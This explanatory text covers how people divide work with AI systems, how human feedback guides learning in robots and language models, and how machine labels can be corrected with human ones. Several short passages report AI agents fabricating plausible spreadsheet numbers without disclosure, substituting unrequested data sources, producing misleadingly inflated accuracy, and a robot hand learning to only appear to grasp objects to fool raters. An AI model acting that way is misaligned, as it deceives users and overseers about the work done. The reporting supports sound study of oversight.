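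| Prediction | Occupations, ordered by a language model | Business processes, ordered by practitioners |
|---|---|---|
| AI steps come in runs | Average run of 1.45 steps, longer than chance | Average run of 1.16 steps, longer than chance |
| AI use spreads to neighbouring steps | 4 to 6 percentage points more likely next to an AI step | Too few cases to test |
| Scattered steps mean less AI use | No detectable effect | Clear effect in the predicted direction |

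The middle result compares similar tasks in different occupations. The increase was 11 points before the researchers allowed for differences between types of occupation or task. When they allowed for these differences, the effect of steps two places away disappeared.

These results fit the model but do not show that people were using chains. Two consecutive AI steps form a chain only if nobody checks the first, and conversation records cannot show whether anyone did. The researchers counted a step as an AI step whether or not someone checked it. An average run of 1.45 steps also means that at least 55% of runs were a single step, and in the business processes at least 84% were. Neighbouring steps may share other features that lead people to use AI for both, and the paper presents its findings as associations.

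A language model ordered the tasks, and it might have put similar ones side by side. Since AI tends to be good at similar tasks, the runs could be a product of the sorting. The researchers shuffled 345 lists of steps that practitioners had ordered and asked GPT-5-mini to restore them. It put 70% of neighbouring pairs in the right order, against 50% by chance, and recovered 24% of the lists exactly. On computer logs of 215,715 real cases, such as loan applications and traffic fines, it ordered 79% of all pairs correctly. Many of its errors came from misreading labels. For example, it put "Request Payment" first in a travel-claim process, where it is the second-to-last step.

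The tests depend on which steps are next to each other, and two steps can be in the right order without being adjacent. The business processes avoid this problem, and the first prediction holds there too. The prediction about scattering has the most practical importance but the weakest support, because the effect appears only in the business processes and its size depends on how close a match the researchers required when copying labels.

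### Failures that repeat and errors that get through

The formula for a chain assumes that each attempt at a job has the same chance of success, even after earlier attempts have failed. Suppose the AI succeeds 90% of the time on half of a firm's jobs and 10% of the time on the other half. Its average success rate is 50%, so the formula gives an average of two attempts per job. But the easy jobs need 1.1 attempts on average and the hard ones need 10, so the overall average is about 5.6.

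*Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* (2026) gives an idea of how often failures repeat. It followed AI agents, which are systems that carry out many steps on their own, through a series of tasks, and about 30% of answers were wrong or missing. When two agents running the same AI model did the same task, one was right and the other wrong in 19% of pairs, compared with the 42% expected if their failures were independent. If one agent failed, the other succeeded only about a third of the time, rather than the expected 70%. A sensible worker would stop retrying and repair the work by hand, an option that the model leaves out.

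Different steps can also fail on the same jobs. When every step must succeed, this overlap makes the first attempt at a job more likely to work, but makes retrying failed jobs less likely to help.

The model also assumes that the person's check catches every error. Suppose the person in the three-step example misses one wrong output in ten. Each attempt then passes the check 33% of the time instead of 26%, and the expected time falls from 15.6 to 12.1 minutes, but about 22% of the accepted work is wrong. If only step 3 goes to the AI, the same miss rate leaves about 1% of the accepted work wrong. A firm that measured only time would count the faster work as a productivity gain and overlook the errors.

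People do miss errors in agents' work. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) had 12 employees of a technology company supervise an agent that used a web browser. The employee and agent got a simple pizza order wrong in one of nine attempts, a list of recipes in five of ten, and a calculation of savings on aquarium passes in ten of twelve. In the failed pizza order, the employee believed the agent's log, which listed three added items, but the cart contained only two of them.

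The researchers then built a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test, the 12 participants found errors faster, but their accuracy barely changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process. The samples are small, but the experiments on explanations found the same pattern.

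Automated checks have similar problems. In *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026), an AI revised its answers to hard financial questions for up to ten rounds while a verifier scored them. Repeated revision could leave errors in place even as the verifier's confidence rose. Accepting only answers with a perfect score reduced errors to 1.48%, but it also meant releasing fewer answers.

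The three-step example depends most on the assumption that a chain takes no longer to check than its last step. Checking step 1 on its own takes 25 minutes, yet a 4-minute check of step 3's output would have to reveal any mistake made in step 1. That may be true of a program that either runs correctly or crashes, but it is less plausible for a report based on the wrong data. If the person had to check all three outputs, each attempt would take 32.5 minutes and the chain would take 127 minutes in total.

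Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains may take longer to check. They argue that chains still save time as long as the extra checking for each added step takes less time than the step would on its own. But the person has to do that extra checking at every attempt. If each of the first two steps adds 3 minutes of checking, the three-step chain takes 39 minutes, more than the 35.4 for assigning steps one by one. Chaining only the first two steps would still save time, with the whole job taking about 27 minutes. Chaining can therefore still save time when checks take longer, but the chains become shorter.

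*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) shows why checking only the final output may not be enough. It traced errors in long runs by AI agents and found 44 in which a verifier had approved something wrong. Of these, 16 began with a wrong decision, 16 with a fabrication, and the rest with a garbled handoff, a misread observation or a faulty brief. Catching an invented fact takes a different check from catching a misunderstood request. Wrong beliefs often entered a plan well before the step that people identified as decisive. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people therefore need to supervise agents while they work. That would use up much of the time that chains of AI steps save.

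### Handing over a step or a whole task

Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, recorded people and AI agents doing the same 16 tasks, such as analysing data, writing reports and designing a logo. They hired three professionals for each task and let them use any tools. About a quarter of the 48 human recordings involved AI. Most of these people used it for particular steps, such as asking for design ideas, and worked 24.3% faster than people without AI, while those who handed it the whole task worked 17.7% slower.

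The people who used AI for particular steps kept most of the usual sequence of work, matching 76.8% of the steps of people without AI, while those who handed over the whole task matched 40.3%. The second group spent their time reviewing and debugging what the AI had produced, which often took longer than doing the work themselves would have.

The evidence for the slowdown is weak because it rests on about three people. Nobody assigned workers to either way of using AI, and the researchers suspect that people with less expertise were more likely to hand everything over to it. These people might have been slow without AI too. The tools also date from 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since.

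The same study found that agents working alone took 88.3% less time than people on tasks that both completed successfully. The researchers could estimate costs for two of the agents, which came to $0.94 and $2.39 a task, compared with $24.79 for a person. However, the agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower, and some failures would be hard to spot in the final output. One agent could not read scanned bills, so it entered made-up but plausible numbers in a spreadsheet without saying so. Another could not extract the figures from company reports that the user had supplied, so it used reports it found online instead.

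In one demonstration, an agent failed a data analysis because it could not find the files in their folders. When a person gathered the files first, the agent did the analysis correctly, and the work took 68.7% less time than a person alone needed. Because both parts had to succeed, each made the other's work more valuable. It helped that the agent's weak step came first, since the person could take it over without interrupting the steps that followed. The researchers suggest assigning steps by how easily a program can do them, so that an agent cleans up a spreadsheet and a person handles work that depends on looking at images. This again divides work by comparative advantage, and it ignores where each step falls in the sequence.

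Earlier trials of coding assistants also found mixed results. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) reviews a laboratory experiment in which developers finished a small, well-defined task 55.8% faster with AI, and field experiments in which 4,867 developers completed 26% more tasks. But 16 experienced developers working on their own mature projects took 19% longer with early-2025 tools, though they had expected to be 20% to 24% faster.

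*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) suggests that checking the AI's work is still the difficult step. Twenty professionals at a technology company had 30 minutes to build a model predicting which employees would leave, using an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The instructions pointed out that the data contained no record of who had left. If a participant simply passed the task on, the agent invented a "left the company" label from some of the data and then predicted the label from the same data. The model appeared to be more than 90% accurate, but it had learned nothing about who leaves.

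Of the 15 people who submitted a trained model, 11 made this error. Their final accuracy was misleading because a mistake in an early step had inflated it. People who delegated more completed more of the task but were more likely to submit invalid work. The seven who best understood their own model had notebooks that were 30% complete on average, compared with 76% for the others. People who trusted AI more beforehand were more confident in their results, but their results were no better. Eight of the 20 could not say afterwards whether the data recorded who had left.

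The time limit was short for a task that job applicants had several days to do, and the task was chosen because agents fail at it. The study also had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether the agent helped overall. It does show that a finished-looking product and a fast worker are not good evidence that anyone checked the steps in between.

### Styles of working with AI

People given the same task and tools divide the work very differently. In an experiment reported in *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?* (Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues, 2026), 244 consultants used GPT-4 to recommend a brand and write a memo about it to a chief executive. About 60% were "cyborgs", who worked with the AI at every step, questioning its answers and asking for changes. Another 14% were "centaurs", who kept control of the analysis and used the AI for selected steps. The remaining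 27% were "self-automators", who handed over the whole process and accepted the results with few or no edits.

In terms of the chaining model, self-automators ran one long chain with a light check at the end, while centaurs kept the steps separate. Centaurs recommended the right brand most often. Cyborgs and centaurs wrote more persuasive memos than self-automators. Cyborgs checked the AI's work often, but some asked the AI to check itself and were convinced when it confidently defended a wrong answer. More frequent checks help only if they bring in something the AI lacks.

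The consultants chose their own styles, so centaurs may have been more accurate because they were better analysts. Habit seems to matter a lot in these choices. In *Delegating or Doing?*, Dizon, Deja and colleagues (2026) asked 73 people to do 16 tasks on a website's records, either by hand, mainly through an AI agent, or by whichever of the two they chose. Differences between people accounted for about half of the variation in how much they used the agent. Whether a task meant creating, reading, changing or deleting a record had no significant effect, even though some of these are riskier to delegate. They concluded that the agent's main benefit may be saving effort rather than time.

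If people choose badly, an employer might prescribe a better way of working. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) tested this in a field experiment in which pairs of people wrote a strategy document with Microsoft's Copilot. Pairs who had to follow a set procedure for working with the AI were half as likely to reach the quality threshold within 30 minutes as pairs who worked as they liked. They progressed more slowly throughout, although the two groups worked at different times of day, which may explain part of the gap. A second, narrower task that people did individually could not show a difference, because most documents earned full marks under both conditions. The experiment tested only one procedure, and one that fitted the steps of the job might do better.

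## Guiding a learning system with human feedback

In the arrangements covered so far, people mostly work with an AI system as it is. They can also steer what it learns by labelling examples, showing it how to do a task, correcting its mistakes or choosing between its attempts. Human guidance and the system's own trials can supply the same information, so more of one can reduce the need for the other. Good guidance raises sample efficiency, meaning the system needs fewer examples, trials or labels to reach a given level of performance.

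Suppose a robot has to make ten choices in a row, with four options each time, and finds out only at the end whether it succeeded. If it guesses, about one attempt in a million succeeds (4¹⁰ = 1,048,576). At ten seconds an attempt, the first success takes four months on average. If a person watches and signals whenever the first five choices are right, the robot can keep them and practise the other five. Each half then takes about 1,000 attempts on average, and the whole job takes less than six hours. But if a simulator can run 10,000 attempts a second, the robot would need less than two minutes on average without help, so hours of human feedback would be wasted.

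### Choosing which examples to label

Suppose a type of seal fails above a certain pressure on a scale from 0 to 1, and an engineer has to inspect each tested seal and label it failed or intact. A test at 0.5 shows which half of the scale contains the threshold, a test in the middle of that half narrows it to a quarter, and so on. After 10 labels the remaining interval is 1/1,024 of the scale, so the engineer knows the threshold to within 0.001. With n tests at random pressures, the nearest test on either side of the threshold is about 1/n away on average, so the same precision takes about 1,000 labels. In active learning, a system uses earlier answers to choose the next example to label.

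The saving depends on reliable answers. If the engineer is wrong 10% of the time, the chance that all ten answers are right is only 35%, and a single wrong one permanently sends the search into the wrong half. Taking the majority answer from five independent inspections at each pressure raises that chance to 92% and requires 50 labels, still far fewer than 1,000.

It also depends on how much each answer reveals. Suppose seals fail only within a narrow band that covers a thousandth of the scale. Nearly every test then shows no failure and rules out only a tiny part of the scale, so finding the band takes about 500 tests on average, even when they are well chosen. An engineer who already knew roughly where to look could avoid most of those tests.

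### Demonstrations and corrections

A demonstration gives a learner one successful attempt to start from, so it doesn't have to find the first success by luck. The simplest way to use demonstrations is to train a system to copy them, making the movement a person made when the camera showed a similar scene. But a small error can put the system in a situation the person was never in, where it has nothing to copy and is likely to make a worse error. If a system has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step and never recovers, it spends an average of 37 steps off course in a 100-step task and 114 in a 200-step task.

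Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) proposed a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The system attempts the task, and an expert says what they would have done in each situation it reached. The system then retrains on the old and new examples and tries again. Because the new examples include the situations that its own errors lead to, it can learn to recover. If each error wastes only two steps, the system loses 2 steps on average in the 100-step task and 4 in the 200-step task. Ross and colleagues proved that when a system only copies an expert, the loss from errors can grow with the square of the task's length. With DAgger, the loss grows in proportion to the length, provided that the expert could recover from an error quickly.

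Labelling every step is tedious, so in a later version, HG-DAgger, the expert watches and takes over only when something goes wrong. Both versions still train the system to copy the expert, so it also learns hesitations and clumsy movements.

### Comparisons and hints

Reinforcement learning lets a system become better than its teacher. The system tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and adjusts itself to earn more. Someone has to define the reward, which is easy for winning a game but hard for a graceful movement or a helpful answer.

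Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained a network to work out the reward from people's choices. People watched pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot or a video game and picked the better one. The network learned to give each clip a score R so that the chance of a person preferring clip 1 to clip 2 was

e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂).

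If two clips score 2 and 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is 73%. The system practised to raise its score while people compared new clips. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time.

Christiano and colleagues also estimated that, for a video game, five hours of labelling at the US minimum wage would cost about $36 and computing about $25. They concluded that reducing the labelling further would soon bring diminishing returns.

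A comparison requires less skill than a demonstration but carries less information, since a choice between two clips conveys at most one bit. Its accuracy also depends on what the person can see. In a post about this work, OpenAI described a simulated robot hand that learned to hover between the camera and an object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object.

Experts can also give hints before any trials take place. Bayesian optimisation chooses which experiments to run when each one is expensive, as when tuning a large model's settings. It builds a statistical model of the results so far and scores each untried setting by how promising it looks. *πBO* (Hvarfner, Stoll and colleagues, 2022) multiplies this score by π(x)^(β/n), where π(x) is the expert's probability that setting x is the best, n is the number of trials so far, and β reflects how much weight to give the expert.

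Suppose β is 10 and the expert thinks setting A is four times as likely as setting B to be the best. After 10 trials, the hint multiplies A's score relative to B's by 4, and after 100 trials by only 1.15. A bad hint therefore wastes early trials but does not mislead the search for ever. On one deep learning task, Hvarfner and colleagues reached the target accuracy 12.5 times faster than with prominent existing methods.

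### Robots that learn from corrections

Human guidance should help most in robotics, where each trial is slow, wears out hardware and often needs someone to reset the scene. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents HIL-SERL, a system that combines demonstrations, corrections and practice.

An operator first spends around five minutes recording about 1,200 examples of success and failure, which are used to train a program that recognises a completed task and gives the reward. The operator then demonstrates the task 20 to 30 times. Next, the robot practises while the operator watches and takes over with a 3D mouse when it gets stuck. Each training step draws half of its examples from the demonstrations and corrections, so these keep their influence as the robot's own attempts accumulate.

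The robots improved faster when the operator made short, specific corrections and otherwise let them explore. Long takeovers that ended in success led the system to overestimate how good its situation was, which could make training unstable.

The system succeeded in all 100 test trials on each of 12 tasks, such as inserting a memory card and fitting a car dashboard. Training took 1 to 2.5 hours a task, except for a timing belt task, which took 6. On the tasks for which the researchers plotted corrections over time, corrections fell to zero by the end of training. Systems trained only to imitate succeeded 49.7% of the time and took 9.6 seconds a task, compared with 5.4 for the full system. Most of them were trained on the same number of attempts and a similar number of corrections.

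On three of the tasks, the researchers also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed.

| Training | Memory card | Car dashboard | Flipping an object in a pan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice with no human input | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Practice after 200 demonstrations, no corrections | 48% | 0% | 100% |
| Imitation of human input, no practice for reward | 29% | 41% | 46% |
| HIL-SERL | 100% | 100% | 100% |

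On the dashboard task, human input raised success from 0% to 41% when the robot only imitated, and from 0% to 100% when it also practised for a reward. Practice therefore increased the effect of human input, as it did on the other two tasks. Corrections stopped being useful on the flipping task, where the robot reached 100% without them by practising after 200 demonstrations.

Most newer systems start from a vision-language-action model, a large network already trained on many robots and tasks to turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at Physical Intelligence used such a model to make espresso, fold laundry and assemble boxes. After each round of attempts, a second network estimated which actions had helped, and they retrained the model on all the attempts with those actions marked. Two rounds of box assembly, each with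 600 unaided attempts and 360 with corrections, doubled the number of boxes completed per hour. For T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 attempts without corrections raised the number folded per hour by half.

Amin and colleagues explain that human corrections fix large mistakes but do little for subtler qualities such as speed, because a person taking over disrupts the robot and even experts are inconsistent. Practice alone was enough for folding T-shirts because the robot could already fold most of them. It had that skill because its model had learned from tens of thousands of hours of human demonstrations.

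Updating a whole model of this size is slow. In *RL Token*, Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026) instead froze the model and trained a small network to adjust its movements at the hardest moments, such as lining up a screw. The success rate for inserting the screw rose from 20% to 65%, and training took between a few minutes and a few hours for each of the four tasks.

*BEE* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) made better use of each correction. If an operator's corrections agree closely on a gripper's sideways position but vary in height, the sideways position is probably what matters. The system therefore takes the robot's departure from the predicted correction in each direction, divides it by how much corrections vary in that direction, and squares the result. If corrections vary by 1 mm sideways and 5 mm in height, a 2 mm departure counts as 4 sideways but only 0.16 in height, so the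 robot is free to find a better height than the operator's.

On three real tasks and one simulated one, this method succeeded 91.2% of the time, against 57.5% for the RL Token method with the same amount of data. It helped most where the starting model was weakest, raising success from 0% to 85% at hanging up snack packets but only from 90% to 100% at plugging in a phone charger. Practice can also make a model worse, as when the RL Token method, with that amount of data, reduced success on the charger from 90% to 58%. It needed about three times as much data to reach 97%.

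The best recent results come from Su, Shen and colleagues (2026), who trained robots in *VLA-Precision* on nine chemistry tasks, such as pushing a stopper into a bottle and brushing out a test tube. The robots first learned mainly from successful and corrected movements, then relied more on estimates of which actions work as those estimates became reliable. After an average of 46 minutes of practice per task, the robots succeeded in 177 of 180 trials (98.3%). The same kind of starting model, trained on more demonstrations but given no practice, succeeded 67.8% of the time.

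On the five tasks for which Su and colleagues report corrections, the operator controlled the robot for about 2,500 steps per task, which is less than three minutes at 15 steps a second. Someone also had to record 60 to 120 demonstrations beforehand and then watch the robot practise. If each demonstration took half a minute, human time would total about an hour and a half per task.

In *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), software does most of the correcting. A scheduler chooses between letting the robot's learned policy act, steering the arm back towards a demonstrated path, and running a program written around the steps of the task. Periodically, the scheduler has the robot work without help to measure how much the robot has learned. As success at moving a ring from one place to another rose from 0% to 88%, the learned policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91%.

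| Source | Tasks | Practice per task | Human input during practice | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | 12 assembly and handling tasks | 1 to 2.5 hours, one of 6 | Corrections, falling to zero | 100% |
| Amin and colleagues | Assembling boxes | 1,920 attempts | Corrections in 720 attempts | About 90% for folding and for labelling |
| Su and colleagues | 9 chemistry tasks | 23 to 87 minutes | About 3 minutes of control | 98.3% |
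| Lin and colleagues | 5 handling tasks | 29 to 131 minutes | Control of 0.77% of steps | 89.7% |

These success rates are hard to compare because the tasks differ. HIL-SERL scored 100% in its developers' tests, 83.7% in Lin and colleagues' tests and 2.8% in Su and colleagues' tests. Su and colleagues used longer tasks, with objects that started in widely varying positions. HIL-SERL also starts with a small network that knows little about the task. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a method with automatic corrections matched HIL-SERL on six tasks, but Lin and colleagues measured it ten points lower on theirs. Researchers tend to choose tasks that suit their own method, so a rival's test is probably the more cautious guide.

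The operator's share of the work has fallen. In tests by Lin and colleagues, an operator controlled 54% of the steps during HIL-SERL's training and 0.77% during their own system's. An earlier system from the same group, *UniIntervene* (2026), had reduced human interventions by 57% relative to HIL-SERL. But the newest robots still received help on 56% of steps, almost all of it from software, so they still learn with guidance, and software now provides most of it. When the researchers removed the task program, success on two tasks fell to zero. Someone has to set up that program, and the count of human-controlled steps doesn't include the time spent on it.

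In *RL-100* (2025), robots with more practice were faster and more reliable on eight tasks than people controlling the same robots by hand. Su and colleagues report that this took an average of 12.1 hours of robot time per task.

### How many hours of guidance to buy

Arabneydi, Islam and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Design Real-World Human-in-the-Loop Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list the trade-off between computing and labour costs among the main choices in designing such systems. The following sum shows how it works, using assumed numbers. Suppose that reaching a fixed target takes machine trials costing C dollars without guidance, that every 5 hours of guidance divides this cost by e (about 2.7), and that an hour of guidance costs $100. With h hours of guidance, the total cost is

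C × e^(−h/5) + 100h.

The first hours of guidance save the most. Adding more is worthwhile until the next hour saves only the $100 in trials that it costs to provide, which happens after h = 5 ln(C/500) hours. If C is below $500, even the first hour saves less than it costs.

| Cost of trials without guidance | Best amount of guidance | Cost of guidance | Cost of remaining trials | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
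| $100,000 | 26.5 hours | $2,650 | $500 | $3,150 |
| $10,000 | 15 hours | $1,500 | $500 | $2,000 |
| $1,000 | 3.5 hours | $350 | $500 | $850 |
| $400 | none | $0 | $400 | $400 |

An hour of guidance is worth more when trials are expensive, so cheaper trials reduce the number of hours worth buying. More effective guidance can lower or raise that number. If 2.5 hours were enough to divide the cost by e, the best amount of guidance for the $100,000 job would fall from 26.5 hours to 15, but the $400 job, which was not worth guiding before, would justify a little over an hour.

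The sum treats guidance and trials as alternatives, yet in the HIL-SERL experiment each made the other more valuable. Both can be true because the sum holds the target fixed, and more of one can then make up for less of the other. For example, when a task requires both person and machine to succeed, a pair can reach a 45% success rate with a person at 50% and a machine at 90%, or the other way round. A stricter target would raise C.

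The assumption that every 5 hours brings the same proportional saving is probably too generous, because the system eventually has nothing left to learn from guidance. Too much guidance can even do harm. Arabneydi and colleagues trained simulated drones to intercept attackers, varying how often the drones took advice on their moves. Drones that took advice 20% of the time did better than those that took it 10% of the time, and their results varied less between runs. But drones that took advice all the time did poorly in new situations, because they had never explored for themselves. The adviser was an algorithm standing in for a person, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of human error.

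### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, made the best-known case against relying on human guidance in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that AI researchers repeatedly build human knowledge into their systems, which helps at first but then holds progress back. In his account, search and learning, which are general methods that use more and more computing, overtake those systems. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

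*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, which, unlike AlphaGo, learned without human games. It started from random play, knowing only the rules. In three days it played 4.9 million games against itself, then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. The researchers also trained a network of the same design on human games. That network played better at first and remained better at predicting human experts' moves, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it in playing strength within a day.

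The calculation above gives the same answer when trials are cheap. If their cost halved every two years, the $100,000 job would fall below $500 in about 15 years, and after that no guidance would save more than it cost. Anyone who accepts this calculation agrees with Sutton about the direction. The remaining disagreement is over how quickly trials become cheap, and for which tasks.

Go is unusually well suited to learning by practice because a computer can simulate the game exactly and tell who won. Two people playing 4.9 million games at an hour each would need about 560 years. A robot making 4.9 million attempts at 30 seconds each would need nearly five years without a break. Simulation can help robots too, and Su and colleagues cite a simulated study in which practice raised success from 4% to 97% after a single demonstration. But simulators still get details of vision and contact wrong,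 and small errors there can ruin a precise task. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) notes that for robot hands, accurate simulation reduces the need for practice on the real robot but does not remove it.

Even running many trials may not be enough if success is rare. The game StarCraft II offers so many possible actions that random play seldom finds a good strategy. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached the game's top level in 2019, therefore began by imitating human players, although it also practised in simulation.

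The lesson also applies less well to goals. Sutton's argument concerns knowledge of how to solve a problem, whereas a person who compares two answers is supplying information about the goal. The rules of Go define winning, but no rule defines a helpful answer or a well-folded shirt, so a person has to judge. Language models fit the lesson in that they improved with more computing, but they learned from text that people wrote. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton criticized this reliance on human text and said he expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models.

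### What AI developers spend on human data

Human feedback became a standard part of training language models because a small amount of it improved the models a lot. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had about 40 contractors write example answers and rank answers from OpenAI's models. People preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger but had no such training. For a model as large as GPT-3, the reinforcement learning took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3.

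AI developers spend heavily on human data but more on computing. Reuters reported in 2025 that Surge AI, which supplies training data written or rated by people, had revenue of more than $1 billion in 2024, and that its rival Scale AI had $870 million. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion in 2024 on computing for research and training, and another $2 billion on running its models. The two suppliers' combined revenue from all their customers was therefore well under half of OpenAI's computing bill.

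The Information reported in 2025 that OpenAI expected to spend about $1 billion that year on data, including human experts and simulated practice environments, and $8 billion in 2030. These figures, from 2024 and 2025, suggest that human data is a growing expense but a small one compared with computing. Spending on both data and computing has probably risen since.

That is the reverse of the calculation above, in which the best plan for a $100,000 job is to spend five times as much on guidance as on trials. Either an extra hour of guidance saves much less computing for a language model than the calculation assumes, or developers get most of their guidance free. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM Should Be Its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) supports the second explanation. It estimates that paying people to write the text that 64 language models learned from would cost 10 to 1,000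 times as much as training the models.

AI systems now do part of the rating. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) kept human ratings of how helpful answers were, but had a model judge which answers were less harmful according to written principles. Google's *RLAIF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) compared human and AI rating by training one summarising model on human preferences and another on an AI system's. People preferred the first model's summaries to those of a model without such training 73% of the time, and the second model's 71% of the time. On average, they had no preference between the two. The researchers estimated that AI ratings cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. People still wrote the instructions for the AI rater and judged the final summaries.

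When a computer can check an answer, a system can learn without human ratings. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero in 2025 by rewarding it for correct answers to problems in fields such as mathematics and programming, with no human demonstrations of how to reason. Its score on a hard mathematics competition rose from about 16% to more than 70%. But its written reasoning was hard to follow and switched between languages, so DeepSeek first trained the released model, R1, on a small set of worked solutions that people had helped prepare.

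## Stretching a small set of human labels with machine labels

People label data to train systems, but also to measure things, such as the share of complaint letters that concern billing or the share of a chatbot's answers that are wrong. Only the average matters for measurement, so individual mistakes do little harm if they cancel out. Human labels are usually accurate but expensive. A language model can label thousands of cases for a few dollars, but its mistakes are often in the same direction.

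Suppose a company wants to know what share of 10,000 letters concern billing, and a language model marks 30% of them as billing letters. The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval gives 29% to 31%. Staff then read 400 letters, picked at random, and mark 100 of them, or 25%. The model had marked 124 of the same 400, because it missed 8 billing letters and wrongly marked 32 others. It was right about 90% of the letters, yet its estimate is about 6 points too high, and the true share almost certainly lies outside the interval. Labelling more letters with the model would narrow the interval without correcting this error.

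Scientists run the same risk when they predict land cover from satellite images, or protein structures from amino acid sequences, and then analyse the predictions as if they were measurements. *Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling* (2025) warns that this can cause considerable bias and lead to misleading conclusions.

### Correcting the machine's average

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) proposed using a few human labels to measure the machine's average error and then remove it. For the letters, this takes four steps.

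1. The model labels all 10,000 letters and marks 30%.
2. Staff label 400 letters chosen at random.
3. On those 400, the model's share minus the staff's share is 31 − 25 = 6 points. Angelopoulos and colleagues call this correction the rectifier.
4. Subtracting 6 from 30 gives an estimate of 24%.

The 95% confidence interval is about 3 percentage points either way, compared with about 4 for the 400 human labels alone. It is narrower because the model and the staff disagree about only one letter in ten, so a sample of 400 gives a more precise estimate of the average difference between their labels than of the share itself.

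Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that such intervals contain the true value as often as they should, however poor the model is. The proof assumes that the labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same population and that the model was not trained on the labelled ones. The method also works for medians and regression coefficients.

A trustworthy interval can still be wide if the model's labels are only loosely related to the staff's. Subtracting them then adds noise, and ignoring the model would give a better estimate. When both kinds of label vary equally, this happens whenever their correlation is below 0.5. *PPI++* (2023) therefore puts a weight λ (lambda) on the machine labels. The estimate becomes the human average plus λ times the gap between the model's average on all cases and its average on the sample, which here is 25 + λ(30 − 31). Setting λ to 1 gives the original method's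 estimate of 24%, and setting it to 0 ignores the model. The best value for the letters is about 0.71, which gives 24.3% and a slightly narrower interval.

### Dividing a budget

With the best λ, the variance of the estimate is approximately

variance of one human label × ((1 − r²)/n + r²/N),

where N is the number of cases with a machine label, n is the number that also have a human label, and r is the correlation between the two kinds of label. The machine labels account for a fraction r² of the variation in the human ones, and buying more of them averages that part out. Only more human labels reduce the rest.

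Suppose a human label costs $5, a machine label costs 5 cents, r is 0.8 and the budget is $1,000. The variance is smallest when the ratio of machine to human labels, N/n, equals r/√(1 − r²) times the square root of the price ratio, which is (0.8/0.6) × 10 = 13.3. The budget then buys about 176 human labels and 2,350 machine labels, which give an estimate as precise as one from about 430 human labels. Spending the whole budget on human labels would buy 200.

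| Correlation r | Human labels | Machine labels | Equivalent number of human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 196 | 400 | 200 |
| 0.5 | 189 | 1,090 | 240 |
| 0.8 | 176 | 2,350 | 430 |
| 0.95 | 153 | 4,670 | 1,210 |

Below a correlation of about 0.2, the machine labels are not worth buying. In every row, most of the money goes to people, even at 0.95, where human labels take $767 of the $1,000. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) applies the method to surveys, adding predictions for a much larger file of people. It argues that even modest accuracy about individuals helps when predictions are cheap and interviews expensive. The row for 0.5 is consistent with that, with a gain of about a fifth for the same money.

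Machine labels make each additional human label more valuable here. When a buyer has 176 human labels and the machine labels correlate with human ones at 0.8, one more human label adds as much precision as 1.7 human labels used alone if there are 1,180 machine labels, and as much as 2.2 if there are 2,350. But a buyer who is satisfied with the precision of 200 human labels can get it for $462 with 82 human labels and 1,090 machine ones, and so needs fewer than half as many human labels. Total demand for human labels therefore depends on whether buyers use the saving to measure more things or to measure them more precisely.

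### Double sampling

Survey statisticians worked this way long before language models. In double sampling, researchers take a cheap measurement from a large sample and an expensive one from part of it. *Is Predicted Data a Viable Alternative to Real Data?* (Fujii and van der Weide, 2016) traces the idea to papers by Neyman in 1938 and Bose in 1943. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that the four-step formula is identical to one Cassel, Särndal and Wretman published in 1976, and that the version with λ matches another standard survey formula, the generalized regression estimator.

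Earlier results were discouraging. Fujii and van der Weide studied poverty surveys, where recording a household's spending takes a long interview but asking about its size, education or possessions is quick. They calculated that double sampling would usually save less than 20% of the cost, and sometimes nothing. Quick questions tended to predict spending poorly, and questions that predicted it well took almost as long as the full interview.

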